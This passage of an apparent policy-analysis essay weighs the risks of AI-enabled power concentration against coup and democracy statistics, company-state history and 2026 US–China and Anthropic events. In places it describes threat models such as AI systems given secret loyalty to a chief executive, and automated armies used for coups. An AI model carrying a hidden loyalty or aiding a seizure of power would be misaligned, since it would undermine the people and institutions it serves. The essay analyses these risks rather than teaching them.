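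Forecasters could instead estimate the chance of a measurable outcome, such as one country producing more than half of world output in 2045. Forethought treats this as roughly the point at which a country could outgrow all the others even if they cooperated. This measure would wrongly exclude a country that gained a decisive military lead with a smaller economy, and wrongly include one that rivals could still deter with nuclear weapons. Forecasters could also estimate the chance that a panel of defence experts, named in advance, would judge that no other country could still refuse the leading country's demands. A large gap between the two estimates would show whether forecasters expected dominance to come from economic growth or from weapons.

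## Historical records for each outcome

When direct evidence is scarce, forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. For domestic autocracy, these cases include hundreds of coups and dozens of failed democracies. For interstate dominance, they are a couple of leading powers, and for corporate control, a small number of trading companies with their own armies. These records differ too much to yield a single base rate for power concentration.

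### Coups since 1950

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 coup attempts, of which 227 succeeded. They counted an attempt when soldiers or other members of the state elite illegally and openly tried to remove the sitting leader, and a success when the plotters held power for at least seven days. *Coups and regimes* later counted 491 attempts and 245 successes in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or about four attempts and two successes per hundred country-years.

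Few countries are close to this average. Eleven countries, led by Bolivia with 23, account for almost a third of the 491 attempts. Europe had only 12 attempts between 1950 and 2010, four of which succeeded. Coups have become less common since the mid-1960s, but the latest version of Powell and Thyne's data tentatively includes an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

The number of recorded coups depends heavily on the definition. Powell and Thyne checked 1,259 alleged coups from earlier datasets and rejected almost two-thirds of them. The rejected cases included plots that nobody carried out, rebellions by people outside the state, and 52 executive coups, also called self-coups.

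The dataset therefore excludes two routes to concentrated power that worry writers on AI. One is a president using AI to escape the limits on the office. The other is a company's chief executive taking over the government through secretly loyal AI, which is excluded because the chief executive is not part of the state.

### Income and democratic survival

Przeworski and Limongi studied how often democracies break down, whether through a coup or otherwise. Their 1997 article *Modernization* covers 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990, excluding six that got at least half their income from oil. It reports incomes in 1985 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices.

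| Income per person | Years of democracy | Breakdowns | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% |
| $2,001–4,000 | 334 | 12 | 3.6% |
| $4,001–7,000 | 341 | 4 | 1.2% |
| Above $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,611 | 39 | 2.4% |

The last income group had no breakdowns in 619 years, but rich democracies could still be at risk. If their true rate of breakdown were 0.48% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that record, and a country's risk over 30 years would be about 13.5%. The record therefore can't rule out a figure as high as Davidson's 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the United States, even before considering how AI might change the risk. It is also weaker evidence than 619 independent observations, because it follows the same countries year after year.

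Wealth may make dictatorships more stable too. Przeworski and Limongi found that dictatorships became more likely to fall as incomes rose to about $6,000, and less likely after that. The data for rich dictatorships are limited, with one transition to democracy in 30 country-years above $7,000, but they give little reason to expect a rich country that lost its democracy to regain it quickly.

Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Debate: Why Democracies Survive*, extended the record to 1920–2019. They estimate that an average electoral democracy in the early twenty-first century has a 60% chance of surviving for 20 years if income per person is $5,000, and a 97% chance at $20,000. The main exception is Turkey, whose democracy broke down between about 2016 and 2018, when it was 70% richer than Argentina in 1975, the previous upper limit for a breakdown. The Wilson Center's *Is Populism Really a Problem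 for Democracy?* also lists Venezuela and Thailand among the wealthiest democracies to have become autocracies.

Something other than wealth may protect these countries. *Income and Democracy* (2009) warns that a country's history can influence both its income and its politics. If history explains the pattern, a country that suddenly became rich through AI might be no safer.

Wealth also seems to protect democracies better against coups than against gradual erosion. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, studied 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries and found that inequality predicted erosion more strongly and consistently than income did. Based on inequality alone, their model estimates the chance of being in a period of erosion in any given year at 4% for a country like Sweden, 8.4% for the United States and 31% for South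 Africa. Erosion lasted nine years on average, so the chance of it starting in a given year is much lower. If AI made a country both richer and more unequal, the higher income would predict a lower risk of erosion, while the greater inequality would predict a higher one.

### Estimates for the United States

Models based on past democratic breakdowns estimate a very low risk for the United States. Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, calls the probability of breakdown there extremely low. Good Authority, a political science website, reports a model that put the probability below 1 in 3,000 for 2016. The same model put the risk 78 times higher in Germany in 1932 and 203 times higher in Chile in 1972. That is still less than 3% for Germany and less than 7% for Chile, although both democracies collapsed the next year.

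Przeworski's own calculation, in *Two days in Adam Przeworski's Diary* (2025), gives a still lower probability of 1 in 1.8 million a year, using a model based on income and past changes of the party in power. But he wrote that neither his theory nor his statistics equipped him to understand the events of February 2025. By November, according to Democracy Paradox's *Adam Przeworski Asks Who Decides What is Democratic* (2025), he saw crises in some democracies but no general crisis of democracy. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that older, more historical theories would have highlighted the risk to American democracy.

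The two American estimates differ by a factor of at least 600, but the possibility that both models are wrong matters more. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that both are wrong and the true risk is 0.5% a year. That possibility alone contributes 0.05% a year, or 1 in 2,000, which is higher than either estimate.

### When erosion ends in breakdown

Brownlee and Miao found that the annual risk of a military coup against a democracy has fallen by 0.9 percentage points since 2000, while the risk of a takeover by an elected leader has risen by 0.6 points. Democracies have therefore become slightly safer overall, but elected leaders are now the main danger to them.

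V-Dem's latest figures, in *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), show that 44 countries were becoming more autocratic at the end of 2025, down from a record 50 in 2021. Twenty-eight of the 44 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those 28 (54%) no longer are. Brownlee and Miao found a much lower rate. In their data, democracy eroded in 30 countries between 2000 and 2019 and then broke down in only eight of them (27%). They also cite a study that put the share above two-thirds.

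These studies measure erosion differently. V-Dem's 54% covers only declines that are still under way, so it leaves out South Korea, where democracy survived an attempt at martial law in 2024, and Turkey, where the decline ended in a stable autocracy.

V-Dem also counts a breakdown when a country becomes an "electoral autocracy", which holds multiparty elections without enough of the freedoms that make them fair. Domestic autocracy requires unchecked rule, and some rulers of electoral autocracies could still lose an election. The 54% is therefore too high to use as the chance that erosion leads to domestic autocracy.

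A country's score can fall sharply without a democratic breakdown, as the United States' did in 2025. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger one-year drop on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, five during military coups and one, Tunisia, during a self-coup. V-Dem no longer considers the United States a liberal democracy, but still rates it an electoral democracy because its elections have remained largely unaffected.

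### Britain, the United States and the nuclear monopoly

No country has ever ruled the world, so the historical record for interstate dominance is limited to the countries that came closest. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain's share of world manufacturing peaked at about 23% around 1880, and that the United States had about 45% in 1953. Their shares of total world output were much lower, at about 9% for Britain in 1870 and 27% for the United States in 1950, according to Angus Maddison's estimates. Both were well below Forethought's threshold of half of world output.

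Political scientists often measure military potential with the Composite Index of National Capability. It averages a country's shares of the world's military spending, soldiers, population, city dwellers, energy use, and iron and steel production. Britain scored about a third in 1816, and the United States scored about 38% in 1945. Britain also had the strongest navy and a global empire, but it did not stop Prussia from defeating Denmark, Austria and France and uniting Germany.

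Two cases are too few to provide a useful base rate. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. This turns zero successes in two cases into one in four, or 25%, but that estimate comes almost entirely from the formula rather than from history.

The cases are more useful for understanding why a large lead might not result in world rule. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. During those years, communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. Historians and political scientists disagree about why the American monopoly did not prevent either event.

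The lead may have been smaller than it seemed. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, the United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. In 1949 an American military committee assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to destroy 30–40% of Soviet industrial capacity but not to force a surrender by itself. The Soviet army might meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

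By the mid-1950s the United States had well over a thousand nuclear weapons, many more than the Soviet Union, and still chose not to start a preventive war, so a shortage of bombs cannot be the whole explanation. Some scholars attribute that choice to moral and political restraint. But the Soviet Union could retaliate by then, at least against America's allies, so fear of retaliation may explain it equally well.

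The political scientist John Ikenberry offers another explanation in *After Victory*, arguing that the United States made its power acceptable to other countries by joining alliances and institutions that limited its own freedom. A leading state that can get much of what it wants by consent has less reason to conquer other countries.

The monopoly also ended sooner than many Americans expected. The CIA had thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Spies in the American programme helped the Soviet Union catch up, which fits Forethought's view that a leader has to work hard to stop its technology from spreading.

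### Companies that ruled territory

The closest precedents for corporate control are the companies that Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman call "company-states" in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020). European rulers wanted trade and influence in distant places but lacked the money and administrators to pursue them directly, so they chartered companies funded by investors. The charters granted trading monopolies and powers that normally belong to states, such as waging war, making treaties and running courts.

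The English East India Company received its charter in 1600 and traded from fortified ports for most of its first 150 years. It raised troops to protect its trade and fight its French rivals. In 1757 its army defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, helped by one of the ruler's commanders, who had secretly agreed to hold back his troops. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The company used this revenue to hire more soldiers and conquer more territory, which it also taxed. By the early nineteenth century, it had around 200,000 troops, most of them Indian.

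The British state took this power back gradually. The company needed a government loan in the early 1770s, and Parliament used the crisis to begin regulating it. A 1784 law put its political decisions under a government board. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on most trade with India in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833. After many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, the Crown took over its territory and army.

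Phillips and Sharman argue that company-states declined as governments became better at ruling distant places themselves, wars became more expensive, and people came to distinguish sharply between public authority and private business. In the 1790s, the Dutch East India Company also lost its independence to the state.

These cases show that a company can use commercial power to become a government, but they don't show how often this happens. Calculating a rate would require counting the companies that could have done the same but didn't. The comparison with AI is also imperfect because the East India Company conquered people far from Britain with Parliament's permission, whereas an AI company might gain power over the government of its own country.

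### When the measures disagree

| Outcome | Common measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic autocracy | Democracy indices | Power that a country or company has over people abroad |
| Interstate dominance | Shares of output or national capability | Better technology, and whether other countries can still refuse demands |
| Corporate control | Market concentration, such as the sum of companies' squared market shares | A company's power over governments |

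The trend in a democracy index depends on how countries are weighted. Nord and colleagues find that the world's average liberal democracy score has fallen by 10% from its 2012 peak if every country counts equally, by 30% from its 2003 peak if countries are weighted by population, and by more than 36% from its 2000 peak if they are weighted by economic output. Weighting by economic output may be the most relevant to AI, because rich countries are more likely to build the most capable systems.

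The capability index can also mislead because it gives a lot of weight to population and heavy industry. It has ranked China above the United States since about the mid-1990s, when American forces were far more advanced.

In Britain between 1813 and 1858, the measures moved in different directions. Britain's share of world manufacturing rose from about 4% in 1800 to 20% in 1860, a sign of growing power over other countries. At home, the Reform Act of 1832 gave more men the vote, so power became less concentrated. The East India Company lost its monopoly and then stopped trading, while its territory grew to include the Punjab in 1849. Someone who tracked only the company's market share would have concluded that its power was disappearing. But by then the government supervised the company closely, and it is debatable how much of the power over this territory was still the company's own.

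### Whether past rates still apply

The strongest reason to doubt all these rates is that they come from a time when anyone seizing power needed other people's cooperation. Davidson told AXRP that mature democracies have been robust against military coups but noticeably less so against executive coups. He also said American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. An automated army might not have that loyalty, in which case decades without a coup would be weak evidence about the future.

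AI would have different effects on how often people attempt coups and how often those attempts succeed. About half of past coup attempts succeeded, so if attempts stayed equally common, even tools that made every attempt succeed would only about double the number of successful coups. A larger increase would require more attempts. That is quite possible in rich democracies, where people may rarely attempt coups because they expect to fail.

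AI could also strengthen some of the old limits. The soldiers in Singh's account join the side that appears to be winning, but AI systems that accepted orders only through a verified legal chain of command would not. 80,000 Hours adds that AI could make government more transparent and help citizens express their preferences more directly. Whether these protections work depends on who designs and controls the systems.

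Past rates can still provide a starting point for the years before AI replaces soldiers and officials. Brownlee and Miao's 97% survival rate over 20 years implies a risk of about 0.15% a year, or 4.5% over 30 years. If, hypothetically, automation made the annual risk five times higher after the first ten years, the 30-year risk would be about 15%. Most of the disagreement would then be about when the risk increases and by how much, which the historical record can't settle.

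The effect of AI on interstate dominance depends on why the American nuclear monopoly did not lead to world rule. If the United States lacked enough bombs and soldiers to control the Soviet Union, AI could remove that obstacle by providing both weapons and an occupying force. If it held back mainly out of restraint, who governs the leading country would matter more. If the main reason was that rivals caught up quickly, the length of the AI lead would matter most.

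The history of company-states is similarly mixed. The East India Company depended on soldiers who could rebel, while AI soldiers might not rebel. But Parliament had already gained control over the company through loans, laws and charter renewals, which didn't depend on a mutiny. An AI company could face the same pressure as long as it needed the state's money or legal protection more than the state needed its AI.

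## Events of 2026 that moved the outcomes in different directions

The events of 2026 did not produce interstate dominance, domestic autocracy or corporate control, but they would have given a forecaster with separate estimates for each reasons to change them, often in opposite directions. The American government used its buying power and export laws against Anthropic, an AI company that sold shares to the public and asked for new laws in the same year. Parliament had similar leverage over the East India Company, which it could control because the company needed its charter and loans. China, which had far less computing power than the United States, drafted export controls of its own.

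### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the summary of a later court opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept that language, but it refused.

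On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The Associated Press' *Judge* (2026) reports that President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first measures against Anthropic.

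Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that officials had illegally punished the company for criticising them. She found no good reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). It stopped the government from ordering other agencies to cut ties and from telling military contractors to drop unrelated business with Anthropic.

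On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expected the full court to grant it because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

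People who see Anthropic's refusal as a check on the state can point to the two uses it prohibited, because a president who wanted to rule unchecked would need to watch opponents and do without soldiers who might disobey. "Any lawful use" would be a weak limit if Davidson is right that American law might already allow military robots that follow presidential orders. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Other suppliers may now be more reluctant to refuse.

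The opposing view is that a company should not decide what an elected government's armed forces may do. According to Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Hegseth's central point is that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and Congress can ban autonomous weapons if voters want that. The government's lawyers also told Lin that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would a piece of hardware. The same opacity would let a company hide a secret loyalty in a model.

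The facts of the dispute are mostly evidence against corporate control, though both sides have identified a real danger. The Pentagon had another supplier almost immediately and ordered Claude's removal within six months, which a government that depended on Anthropic could not have done. The evidence on domestic autocracy is mixed. The executive branch punished Anthropic for refusing to drop limits on surveillance and weapons, but a court then ruled part of the punishment illegal. The dispute has little bearing on interstate dominance as long as the American military can buy comparable AI elsewhere.

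### The model withdrawal and the access framework

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Trump had just signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give officials access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) describes the export controls as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5.

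OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the Trump administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Officials reportedly finished the access framework in early August but did not publish it. In early November they were still refusing to release information about it (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026).

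Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Just Security, a legal and policy publication, stressed that the June order creates no mandatory system, and argued that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose one without authority from Congress. Lawfare's analysis and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both conclude that the system works like licensing in practice. These positions are compatible, because a developer with no legal duty to submit a model for review may still choose to do so after seeing a competitor lose its best products for 19 days.

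Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had overreacted to predictable safety concerns without hiring the experts it needed. He called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* similarly describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

The withdrawal is strong evidence against corporate control in the United States at present, because one department took a leading company's best models off the market and the company complied. But the lack of published rules makes domestic autocracy somewhat more likely. Before the order, the James Madison Institute, a think tank, warned that an administration able to delay a company's revenue could extract concessions from it, at first for the public good and later to restrict speech. If officials reject a model under secret criteria, its developer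 can't easily show that a more compliant rival got better treatment. Early access also gives the executive branch a few weeks with a model that Congress, the courts and the public cannot yet use. Publishing the criteria would make favouritism easier to detect, and the government could still stop an unsafe release.

The effect of such restrictions on interstate dominance depends on how long they last. Forethought expects a country to outgrow the rest of the world only if it tries hard to stop its technology spreading, and keeping foreigners away from the best models is one way to do that. Stratfor fears that limits on release will slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell their models abroad. A pause of under three weeks is too short to tell which effect would be larger.

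### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, describes two kinds of control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, and everyone who buys ordinary shares divides the remaining 49.9%.

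The founders' share has no economic value, and issuing more stock can't dilute it, so the founders keep their majority even though each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two limits on the share. If most of the founders can't agree, its votes follow those of the public shareholders, and if the number of founders at the joint company stays below three for 90 days, the share disappears. Four founders can therefore decide a general vote while all seven remain, and two could do so if only three were left.

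The trust's power to choose directors has no expiry date. However, Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like a good governance body rather than one devoted to AI safety. Some of the rules are also hard to check, because loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found shortly before the filing that the agreement governing the trust was not public.

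Legal scholars disagree about how much to expect from such arrangements. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas called the structure one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance, but also a gamble on the trustees' character. The founders helped select the first trustees, which could protect the company's mission or make the trustees less independent. Frazier had seen no explicit rule giving the board the final say over whether to release a dangerous model.

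Formal powers can also fail when someone uses them. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back within four days, while most of the directors who had fired him left. Anthropic's trustees might face the same pressure from staff and shareholders, particularly now that the company has raised a record $81.3 billion from its listing (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026).

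None of this gives Anthropic power over a government, so the filing barely changes the probability of corporate control. For example, the founders' votes wouldn't have helped keep Fable 5 on sale in June, because shareholders can't overrule the Commerce Department. The filing does affect who would benefit if corporate control happened, since a small group would hold the power, with little influence from the people who own most of the company.

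The effect on domestic autocracy depends on which company Anthropic is compared with. Investors would find it harder to remove Anthropic's leaders than those of a company with one vote per share, but a single founder with a majority of the votes would face fewer checks than seven founders and a trust. A chief executive who wanted to give military AI a secret loyalty would not ask shareholders to vote on it, so whether directors and staff could discover the plan probably matters more than who elects the board.

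### Chinese computing power and export controls

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that the centre has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

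A country can spread its chips over many smaller sites, so a fourteenfold difference between two sites does not mean that the United States as a whole has fourteen times as much computing power as China. The gap could also shrink. If Horinger's capacity doubled every year, it would reach Colossus 2's present size in just under four years, though American companies will presumably keep building too. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports that Huawei's newest chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models. This is only modest evidence that China is catching up, because running a finished model for customers is an easier test than training a frontier one.

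The computing gap makes American dominance more likely and Chinese dominance less likely. The overall probability that any country becomes dominant probably rises slightly, because dominance is more likely when one country has a large lead than when two rivals are equal. But a lead in computing, like the lead over China that CFR asked about, falls well short of interstate dominance. The gap has little direct effect on how either country is governed, or on whether American companies obey their government.

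On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft would restrict deploying listed models overseas but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

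China's commerce ministry says the draft is partly meant to prevent misuse and expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable. AsiaOne, in its headline, links the draft to China's rivalry with the United States. It could serve both purposes, and its effect on interstate dominance is uncertain. Foreign customers could still rent the restricted models but would find it harder to run their own copies, which would make them more dependent on China. If they turned to American suppliers instead, they would become more dependent on the United States. Generous licences for open models would weaken both effects.

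The draft gives the Chinese state another way to control the country's AI companies, which makes corporate control there less likely. It also strengthens a government that already faces few domestic checks, which might slightly raise estimates of domestic autocracy that count existing autocracies.

### Amodei's proposal to block risky training

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed American legislation that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and allow evaluators to work inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

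David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), a phrase that usually means companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. A company as large as Anthropic can afford evaluators and legal teams more easily than a new competitor. If the rules reduced the number of developers, the government would have fewer suppliers, and corporate control could become more likely even though officials had gained a new power over the companies.

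The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX had supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. This could mean that competitors who understand the technology share his fears, or that established companies would all benefit from keeping newcomers out, and their support is not enough to tell which is true.

Accepting disadvantages that rivals do not would be better evidence of sincerity. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October filing as a refusal to adopt most of the slowdown alone. In the November essay, Amodei then announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. That is some evidence of sincerity, though the 14-day wait is much shorter than the one he wants the law to require.

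The effect of a law allowing the government to stop AI training on domestic autocracy depends on who holds that power, as with other kinds of oversight. A president with sole authority could block a critic's company and let a loyal one continue, which would be harder if courts or Congress shared that authority. The administration has already shown that it can stop a release without such a law, so legislation with firm limits could leave the executive with less discretion than it has now.

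The proposed wait would slow an intelligence explosion in the United States and give other countries more time to catch up. That makes American dominance less likely, but it could help China if Chinese developers did not wait too. The computing gap reduces this risk, since a country far behind in chips may be unable to take the lead in an extra two or three months.

### The events compared

The table shows the direction in which each event seems to move each outcome, compared with what a forecaster might have expected without that event, but not how far. Counting the entries can't produce a probability, because one successful AI-enabled coup would matter more than any number of small changes in the other direction. Four of the seven events also involve Anthropic, so they are weaker evidence about other companies than four unrelated cases would be.

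Every entry is a judgement open to dispute. Someone who thinks the courts restrained the executive effectively might reverse the domestic autocracy entry for the Pentagon dispute, and a decision by the full appeals court could justify changing it.

| Event | Interstate dominance | Domestic autocracy | Corporate control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon excludes Anthropic | Little effect, because other suppliers remain | Raises it slightly, because refusing the executive becomes costly, though one court limited the punishment | Lowers it, because the state can replace a supplier |
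| The Commerce Department makes Anthropic withdraw two models | Unclear, because it keeps technology at home but may help Chinese sellers | Raises it slightly, because the executive acted with few clear rules | Lowers it, because the company complied |
| Officials keep the access framework secret | Little effect | Raises it, because outsiders can't check for favouritism | Lowers it, because developers need officials' goodwill |
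| Anthropic's founders and trust keep control after the listing | No direct effect | Unclear, because investors have less influence but no single founder has control | Little effect, because the state can still overrule the company |
| Epoch AI finds a large computing gap | Raises it for the United States and lowers it for China | Little effect | Little effect |
| China drafts export controls | Unclear, because buyers may come to depend on either country | Raises it slightly, if existing autocracies count | Lowers it in China |
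| Amodei proposes a power to block training | Lowers it for the United States, but may raise it for China | Depends on whether courts and Congress share the power | Lowers it, unless the rules drive out smaller competitors |
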